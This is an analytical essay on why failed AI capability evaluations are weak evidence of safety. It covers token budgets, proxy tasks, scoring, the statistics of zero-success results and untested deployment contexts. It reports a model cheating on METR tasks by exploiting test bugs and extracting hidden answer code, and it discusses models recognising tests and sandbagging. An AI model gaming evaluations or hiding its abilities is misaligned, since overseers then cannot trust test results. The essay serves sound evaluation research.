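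For a long task, a small token budget can make failure certain. One of the two cybersecurity tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded a failure for every model, including those able to finish with a larger budget, so the failures would not have been evidence of inability.

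Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI also found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks tend to be long. With 2.5 million tokens, the best current models were estimated to succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was 14 hours.

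Newer models generally make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for its successor. This weakens arguments like the one Anthropic made about Opus 5.5, that a model is safe because it is only modestly better than one already judged safe. Comparing two models at the same small budget can miss much of the difference between them.

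Testers also have to decide how many attempts count. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that developers can usually turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one.

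The relevant score depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system usually knows when an attack has worked, so the relevant score is the best of many attempts. A patient who asks a model for advice often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and has to rely on the first. Consistent with this, McFadyen and colleagues found that submitting further answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised the score by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

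### Proxy tasks that the real task does not require

Evaluators can't ask a model to attack a real power station, so they use a substitute task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing the substitute is reassuring only if any model that could do the real task would also succeed at the substitute.

Anthropic made this kind of argument about a set of challenges in exploiting flawed programs. As AI Lab Watch quotes it, a model without these skills is unlikely to carry out autonomous operations or give experts meaningful help, because real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts. The argument is reasonable when the real attack consists of the test task plus extra difficulties. But an attacker can also get into a system without exploiting a program, by using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. Failure on the challenges is evidence that a model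 can't use one route into the system, but gives little information about the others. Whether a proxy is valid therefore depends on threat modelling, because testers can choose the right substitutes only if they know the routes.

A proxy can also be easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. The programs in CyberSecEval 2 were easier to attack than real software because each contained a flaw that an attacker could reach. But the model had no debugger, which any real attacker would use, and restrictions like this largely caused GPT-4 Turbo's failures. Before concluding that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task, testers have to check that the proxy is easier in every way that matters.

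The inference also assumes that tasks are difficult for models in roughly the same order as for people. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this. Newer models did better overall than their predecessors but worse on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. If abilities do not improve together, a model may fail a simple proxy task and still succeed at the harder task that evaluators thought required it.

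### Scoring rules that misclassify success

Glazunov and Brand found errors that made scores too low in some cases and too high in others in one category of CyberSecEval 2, where a model had to make a program crash. When they added a tool that reliably detects memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt with the original prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.32. Its answers had not improved, so the original scoring had probably missed about half of the successes. An unintended shortcut also made some of the programs very easy to crash, and removing it cut the model's best Naptime score from 0.76 to 0.55.

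A scoring rule can be accurate but too coarse. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that security benchmarks commonly count a crash as a successful exploit, although an attacker who wants control of a machine still has much more to do. They divide the process into 16 steps, from running the flawed line of code to executing any program the attacker chooses. They gave publicly available models a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes it. In May 2026, they found that the models routinely caused crashes but did not reliably get further.

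Counting crashes would make those models look more dangerous than they were. Counting only complete control can understate the danger, because a model that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that fails at the start. A skilled attacker might supply that last step, or a slightly better model might complete it without help. Only the detailed score shows how close the failure was. In this case the margin did not last long, since Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold in September.

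Cheating is harder to score. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts:

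| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure confuses propensity with capability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. If METR counts it as a success, it credits the model with a skill the model may lack. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The lowest figure is the most reassuring but also the most likely to understate what the model can do.

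METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. These may be good reasons, but the conclusion depends very little on the time-horizon test, and a reader who saw only the conclusion and the 11.3 hours could easily think otherwise.

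### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. One run cannot show how fast awareness grows in general, but later models, including Mythos 5.2, also show it. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

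A model that recognises a test may still try to do well on it, so awareness undermines the detection premise only if the model also sandbags. GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking to get higher scores is evidence of the opposite tendency, at least on ordinary software tasks. It is weaker evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score may lead a developer to restrict the model.

Unlike the other problems, sandbagging is likely to get worse as models improve. A bad prompt can handicap a model of any ability, but recognising a test and planning around it takes skill. The chance of missing a dangerous capability may therefore be highest for the most capable models, and more runs would not reduce it if the model held back in all of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that the existing tests for covert capabilities are weak because the models are probably aware of the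 tests, testers have plausibly failed to draw out their full abilities, and the models could plausibly sandbag. This criticism applies to the inability premise in Anthropic's *Risk Report*.

METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies, and says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. This reasoning resembles Earl Warren's argument about sabotage, but it can be sound because there are three possibilities to consider instead of two. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of being openly flawed but not dangerous, a 15% chance of being well behaved, and a 5% chance of hiding serious misalignment. If testers then see no misbehaviour, they can rule out the first possibility. The chance that the model is well behaved rises to 75%, and the chance that it is hiding serious misalignment rises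 to 25%.

### Whether evaluations can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) draw a stronger conclusion from these problems in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They claim that successes can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but failures can never establish an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers found the best method, and further training, better tools or new ways of interacting with the model might still produce a success. A model may also learn a missing skill from material it reads during a task. Project Naptime is their main example.

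Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, also treat test results as a lower bound, but their mathematical model gives a way to say how far above that bound the truth is likely to be. They place dangers on a single scale of severity. Let *T* be a threshold on that scale, let *y* be the most severe danger the model is really capable of, and let *r* be the sensitivity of the tests, the rate at which they detect dangers at each level. If *r* is constant between *T* and *y*, the probability that the tests detect nothing above the threshold is:

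exp(−*r* × (*y* − *T*))

Suppose the tests have a sensitivity of 2 per unit of severity. They will miss a model that exceeds the threshold by 1.5 units with a probability of exp(−3), or about 5%, and one that exceeds it by 0.1 units with a probability of exp(−0.2), or about 82%. A negative result is therefore strong evidence that a model is not far above the threshold, but almost no evidence that it is not just above it. If the formula's assumptions hold, the tests can support an upper bound with a margin, such as "probably no more than 1.5 units above the threshold".

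It is hard to know *r*. If the prompt is very poor or the model sandbags, the sensitivity may be close to zero at every level, and the calculation will give a confident but wrong answer. The formula also assumes that dangers fall in a single order, and AISI's finding of uneven progress makes that doubtful.

Later evidence mostly supports Barnett and Thiergart. The cybersecurity results are what we would expect if testers routinely stop too early, and METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours is so wide that it hardly bounds anything. But McFadyen and colleagues showed that testers can sometimes measure where extra effort stops helping. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

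McFadyen and colleagues emphasise that even that plateau is not an upper bound on capability. It shows the limit of one method, and their techniques were deliberately simple. In the same HealthBench runs, allowing repeated submissions raised the share of successful runs by about 14 percentage points over the first answer, so testers who had accepted only one answer would have measured a lower limit. GPT-4 Turbo's results with the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt would also have levelled off, at half the score it later reached.

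The claim that evaluations cannot set upper bounds is therefore correct if a bound means a proof that the model cannot do more under any realistic conditions, which is claim 5, but too strong if it means that failures can never be good evidence of a limit. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow an exception for misuse. Testers only have to find everything that an attacker could get the model to do. They can have advantages that attackers lack, including versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. If a well-equipped team fails, that is good evidence that a less skilled attacker with less access would fail too.

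The exception holds only if the developer keeps the model from being stolen, since a thief would gain the same advantages, and the testers are better than the attackers at finding uses for the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and in 2024 they considered it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threats or failed to bring out the models' full capabilities. The exception does not cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

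### Checking the elicitation

A developer can reply that testers can check whether elicitation was good. One check is to raise the token budget until the results stop improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point where more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. This guards well against stopping too early but not against a poor method, as the flat scores from a bad prompt show.

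Another check is to have independent teams test the same model and see whether they find the same ceiling. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had earlier scored it at 0.51. Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, so the difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and AI Lab Watch, which reports the figures, suspects that weaker elicitation explains Anthropic's lower score. Whatever the cause, the comparison showed that 0.21 was not the model's limit under all reasonable test conditions.

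AISI and the security company Irregular ran separate sets of private cybersecurity tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns respectively. Both found that success kept rising with the budget, more so for newer models, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one test set. These findings support the view that tests with smaller budgets miss capabilities. But the teams did not identify a common ceiling, so their work does not establish how much their own tests missed.

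Suppose two teams reach the same ceiling, and each would miss a capable model 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time, and the likelihood ratio in favour of inability rises from about 3 to about 11. If they use the same tools and published techniques, they may both miss it for the same reason, and in the extreme case the second team's result adds no evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when the teams work differently, for example when one uses better tools and the other trains the model further on the task.

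Testers can also try their evaluation on a model they know has the capability, as laboratories run a chemical test on a sample known to contain the substance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones with a large enough budget. An evaluator who saw the model fail with 10 million tokens would learn, without a theory of elicitation, that the test was inadequate. This check is direct and takes little work, but it requires a model that has the capability, and there may not be one yet for the most dangerous capabilities. A test that passes the check could still miss the capability in a different model, particularly one that sandbags.

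Outsiders can judge these checks only if developers report them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of published evaluation reports, found that most omitted the level and type of access evaluators had to the model. Readers of these reports cannot tell whether the testers had a version without safeguards, and therefore whether they had any advantage over an attacker. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a restrictive test.

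Together, these checks can give good support to the detection premise for the tasks and tools tested, and for attackers whose methods are no better than the testers'. They do much less to rule out a model that underperforms for every team, because such a model would also produce agreement between teams and a flat curve. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot check whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

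## What repeated failure shows about contexts like those tested

Even with the best elicitation, a model that succeeds only occasionally will usually fail a short test. After a run of failures, statisticians can calculate how high the success rate could still be, assuming the attempts are independent.

### The limit that zero successes set

Let *s* be the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances on another, the probability that the model fails all *n* of them is:

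(1 − *s*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on the success rate *s* is the value at which *n* straight failures would happen 5% of the time. At any higher rate, they would happen less often. Solving (1 − *s*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% for 300 attempts.

For small values of *s*, the logarithm of 1 − *s* is close to −*s*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, in response to surgeons who claimed that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications. The approximation is poor for shorter series. After five failures, the rule gives a limit of 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

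| Failures without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this limit allows in 10,000 further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A developer who has seen 300 failed attempts and no successes therefore cannot rule out about 100 successful attacks in 10,000 uses. Even a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, which would fail all 300 test attempts 97% of the time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 uses.

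These "uses" have to resemble the test attempts. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on the test inputs sets no upper limit on the rate in deployment without a further assumption linking the test inputs to deployment. The calculation therefore supports claim 2 but nothing stronger. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can set an upper bound on what a model can do. The calculation is consistent with their view because it limits only the success rate under fixed conditions, not the model's capability.

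The probability that the rate is below 1% depends on what someone believed before the test, so the 95% figure should not be read as that probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and thought it 95% likely that the risk was below 0.75%, then after seeing the results from the 167 patients they would think it 95% likely that the risk was below 0.11%.

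Winkler and his co-authors recommend using such background knowledge openly instead of a default assumption that looks cautious. Their advice is harder to follow for AI models, because a new model may differ from its predecessor far more than one contrast agent differs from another. The choice of default makes a large difference. If a tester starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and then sees 300 failures, the chance of no success in 10,000 further attempts is about 3%. With another common default, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the chance is about 17%.

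### Capable models that fail every time

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that underpowered experiments were common in research on language processing. In a capability test, power is the probability that a model with success rate *s* succeeds at least once in *n* independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

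According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, it would fail five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Testers would need nine attempts for at least a 95% chance of one or more successes.

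The 30% is uncertain, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with true rates from about 7% to 65%. AISI ran several other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, only five times each at its full budget of 100 million tokens. None finished, which rules out only success rates above about 45%. A model with a true rate of 7% would fail all five attempts about 70% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts at the full budget. This alone is weak evidence that it was worse than Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and succeeded three times between them, Mythos Preview would have all three successes about one time in ten. The number of steps completed is more informative, because every attempt contributes to it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

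Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack, aimed at industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness against such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since the newer version would do at least that much better almost one time in five if the two were equally good. But the success on Cooling Tower shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. A limit on a success rate applies only to the model version tested, even if a later version has the same name.

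### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The argument is about "harm rates", the share of test prompts that lead a model to produce harmful output, but the same mathematics applies to the share of attempts that succeed at a dangerous task.

Kaur starts with two hypotheses about the model. It has either a higher, unacceptable harm rate *a*, or a lower, acceptable rate *b*. The probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *a*)ⁿ under the first and (1 − *b*)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate:

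((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))ⁿ

This is a likelihood ratio for the danger, so a smaller number is more reassuring. Kaur sets *b* at half of *a* because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who began at even odds would still think the higher rate 44% likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the factor is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

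| Higher and lower rate | Factor after 300 clean trials | Factor after 520 clean trials | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.985 | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.999 | 0.997 | 460,514 |

For a fixed set of prompts, zero harmful outputs is the most reassuring result possible. The factor for a clean result at the largest number of trials the budget allows is therefore the strongest support for safety the test could provide, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. Kaur proves in two theorems that, for any strength of evidence a regulator requires, there is a harm rate above which a clean test within budget can provide it and below which none can. With a budget of 100,000 trials and a requirement that the odds be at least halved, that rate is about 1 in 72,000.

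Scoring the same results again cannot raise the ceiling, but a stricter scoring rule, which counts more outputs as harmful, can make the event more common and may lift it above the boundary. A developer could use Lee and Brumley's 16 steps towards a working exploit this way, since a model will reach the early steps more often than the last one. The developer would then have a limit on the rate of partial success, which also limits the rate of complete success if every complete success must pass through the counted step.

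If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, a clean result has to cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold to justify release. That takes 915 trials when the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The most serious harms may well be rare, and for those a developer needs strong evidence but can't run enough trials to get it.

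A rate is hard to distinguish from half that rate, and for capabilities the rival hypothesis is often that the model cannot do the task at all. Then *b* is zero and the factor is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 520 trials, the factor is 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

Kaur also uses these formulas to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. At a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so by Kaur's formula seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. A single harmful output both points towards danger and carries less evidence than a clean result only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

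### Tests that can conclude a capability is absent

Most significance tests start by assuming no effect, and testers who find nothing keep that assumption. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. Testers may conclude that the rate is lower only if their results would be improbable at the threshold.

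To conclude with a 5% error rate that a model's success rate is below 1%, testers need 299 attempts without a success. Ten attempts can't justify that conclusion even if all of them fail, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail all ten about 90% of the time.

Power now means the chance that a model whose true success rate is below the threshold passes the test. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a tenth of the threshold rate, but it would pass a test that allows no successes in 299 attempts only 74% of the time. If testers instead plan 473 attempts and allow one success, they keep the same 5% error rate, and this model would pass about 92% of the time.

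Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, in which testers weigh the evidence after every attempt and stop as soon as it is strong enough either way. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. To distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, testers need 628 attempts with a fixed-length test but could stop after 326 straight failures with a standard sequential test. This saves a lot of compute on long hacking tasks that use tens of millions of tokens each.

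Testing many capabilities at once increases the chance of clearing one by mistake. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% error rate, at least one test will wrongly clear it about 64% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. At a threshold of 1%, each of the 20 capabilities would then need 597 failures instead of 299.

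In an ordinary test, the same correction can make it easier to miss a danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI models help people do harm, warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. Its tests start by assuming that the model gives no help, so a stricter standard makes help harder to detect. If a test instead starts by assuming that the danger is present, a stricter standard makes it harder to declare the model safe.

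Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. The finding depends on those thresholds, which are open to dispute when the developer has not stated a rate.

### A trial of novices in the laboratory

Low power also affects experiments with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled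 producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

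The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder, which left too few successes to compare. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have found no significant difference 64% of the time if the models had doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio for no effect over a doubling is therefore only about 1.5. Over a tripling it is about 3.5, which is still modest.

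Other measurements from the same trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that they help at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison would have had with enough successes, but it uses far more of the data than the nine completions alone.

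The trial's researchers conclude that models from mid-2025 did not "substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is fair if "substantially" means about threefold or more, but the trial does not exclude a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests for this reason. In these tests, researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large. With results like this trial's, they could claim safety if they had named a threefold increase, but not if they had named a twofold one.

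The estimate also describes beginners using that summer's models after four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and that newer models make fewer errors on some of the work their participants struggled with.

### When attempts are not independent

If the 300 attempts consist of 25 tries at each of 12 tasks, the later tries at each task add less information than tries at new tasks would. A model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, because it still lacks the same knowledge or repeats the same mistake.

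Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same group. With 25 attempts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 300 attempts give about as much information as 88 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 3.4% instead of 1%.

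Kaur calls this a rough correction and prefers to model the variation between groups directly. For the same example, a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from task to task, gives a limit of about 2%. If the model being tested either always or never solved a given task, the 300 attempts would count as only 12, and the limit would be 22%. These limits all apply to the average success rate over tasks like the 12 that the testers chose.

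What testers count as one attempt also matters. An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without reference to the first. Kaur thinks miscounting trials is the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easy it is to confuse a failure rate per prompt with a failure rate per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. The share of responses that are harmful is closer to what users would encounter, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Kaur looked at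 nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

Independent runs can still share a setting. AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones all took place on one simulated network, so they measure the success rate on that network. To estimate the rate across networks, testers would have to sample networks as well as attempts. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) finds that the number of tests needed to support a claim about several environments at once depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

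### Whether failures are evidence of incapacity

Dependence between attempts is most extreme when a single cause, such as a missing tool or the model's decision to hold back, makes them all fail. This bears on Kaur's separate argument about claim 5, the claim that a model lacks a capability altogether. Kaur compares a model that can produce a harmful output under some elicitation procedure with one that cannot under any. Kaur argues that a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever *n* is", because success is so rare that even a capable model would be expected to fail.

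Kaur's own formula for general procedures does not support this claim. Let *c* be the probability that the testers' procedure draws out a success from a capable model on each independent trial, and assume that an incapable model never succeeds. Then *n* failures multiply the odds that the model is capable by (1 − *c*)ⁿ. If *c* is 0.001, this factor is 0.59 after 520 trials and about 0.00005 after 10,000. If *c* is 0.9, as it might be for a skilled team working for days, the factor is 0.1 after one trial and 0.001 after three. The factor, which is the likelihood ratio, stays near 1 only while *n* × *c* is far below 1, so the claim holds for small tests for rare events but not for every *n*.

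There is a better argument for something close to Kaur's conclusion. The testers may have been using the wrong procedure. Let *w* be the probability that a capable model would never succeed with their procedure. After *n* failures the factor is:

*w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

If *w* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.05, the factor is 0.68 after 10 failures, 0.26 after 50 and 0.205 after 100. It never falls below 0.2, so no number of failures can cut the odds by more than a factor of five. If the prior probability that the model is capable is 0.3, failures can't lower it below about 0.08. Kaur's claim is nearly right if *w* is close to 1 and badly wrong if *w* is small.

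Theoretical work on concealment gives a reason to think that *w* is above zero. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) presents a proof that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability. A safety case built only on behavioural tests therefore has to assume that the model cooperates, so it cannot guarantee that the ability is absent. The proof does not establish how likely a model is to conceal an ability, and *w* depends on that likelihood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

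Testing the procedure on a model known to have the capability gives an estimate of *c* but little information about *w*. Kaur wants laboratories to publish this estimate, but almost none do.

Repeating the same procedure does not reduce *w*. In the example above, another 100 failures would lower the factor only from 0.205 to 0.200. If the testers instead tried different tools and this reduced *w* from 0.2 to 0.05, continued failure could cut the odds of capability by up to a factor of 20.

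## Why untested contexts need a further premise

Suppose a developer has dealt with every problem described so far. Its tests draw out the model's best performance, the attempts are independent, and the model has failed all three million of them. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is then about one in a million. But 20% of uses after release will take place in a context the tests left out, such as the model working alongside other AI agents. The one-in-a-million limit applies only to the other 80% of uses. In the untested 20%, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the developer can only say that the overall rate is below about 20%, however many more failures it records in the tested contexts.

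A premise that connects the untested context to the tested ones could lower it. For example, the developer might have reason to think that the weakness that made the model fail on its own would also make it fail in a group. Claim 3 needs one such premise, and claim 4 needs one for every unsampled context. These premises may have good support, but that support has to come from something other than the number of failures.

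### What changes on deployment

Several things can differ between a test and later use:

- Users differ in skill. An expert can correct a model's mistakes halfway through a task, and an attacker looks for exactly the inputs that the developer did not try.
- Inputs arrive in different proportions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a language model tested on text in which toxic messages are rare, and then used by people who write mostly toxic messages.
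- Customers connect the model to tools, accounts and networks that the sandbox lacked.
- Time and budget grow. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI introduced a "max" setting that gives the model the most time to reason.
- Other agents join in. The same release added an "ultra" mode, in which the model uses subagents to speed up complex work.
- People improve the model after release, by writing better prompts and software for it or, if they have a copy, by training it further.
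- The number of uses is far larger than the number of tests.

If deployed uses resemble the tests, a developer can account for the number of uses by calculating how high the success rate could plausibly be, given zero successes in testing. Other differences between testing and deployment raise the question of whether the test results apply at all.

### Which regularities carry over

People usually estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed from how often similar attempts have succeeded. But every attempt belongs to many classes, which can have different success rates. If a customer uses a model with a commercial scanner to try to break into a system next March, that attempt belongs to the class of attempts by this model, which has failed 300 times out of 300. It also belongs to the class of attempts by AI models with scanners, and other models in that class may have succeeded 40 times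 out of 100. Philosophers call the choice between such classes the reference class problem, and we can't make that choice from the success rates alone.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well for insurers, who have records on drivers of nearly every age and district. An unsampled context has no records, so the developer has to use a broader class, such as all attempts by this model, which amounts to assuming that the scanner makes no difference.

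In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman raised a deeper version of the problem by asking which regularities in past cases we may project onto new ones. An object is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

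We can call an attempt "confined" if it takes place in the testers' sandbox and fails, or takes place anywhere else and succeeds. All 300 test attempts failed in the sandbox, so all 300 were confined. The results therefore fit two generalisations, that the model's attempts always fail and that they are always confined. The first implies that customers' attempts will fail, and the second implies that they will all succeed, because customers work outside the sandbox. Further failures in the sandbox would support both generalisations equally.

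Goodman's answer was that we should prefer words with a record of successful projection. People have relied on "green" for centuries and never on "grue". By this rule "fails" seems a better word than "confined", but there are two reasons to doubt this for AI models. First, we know of nothing that would make emeralds change colour on a given date, but we do know of mechanisms that produce the "confined" pattern. For example, a sandbox may lack a debugger that every customer has, or a model may recognise a test and hold back. Second, projecting failure from one set-up to another has a poor record. GPT-4 Turbo's failures on Meta's buffer overflow tests, for example, disappeared once it had Naptime's tools. By Goodman's standard, that record counts against predicting that a model that fails with poor tools will also fail for users with good ones.

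### Reweighting and its limit

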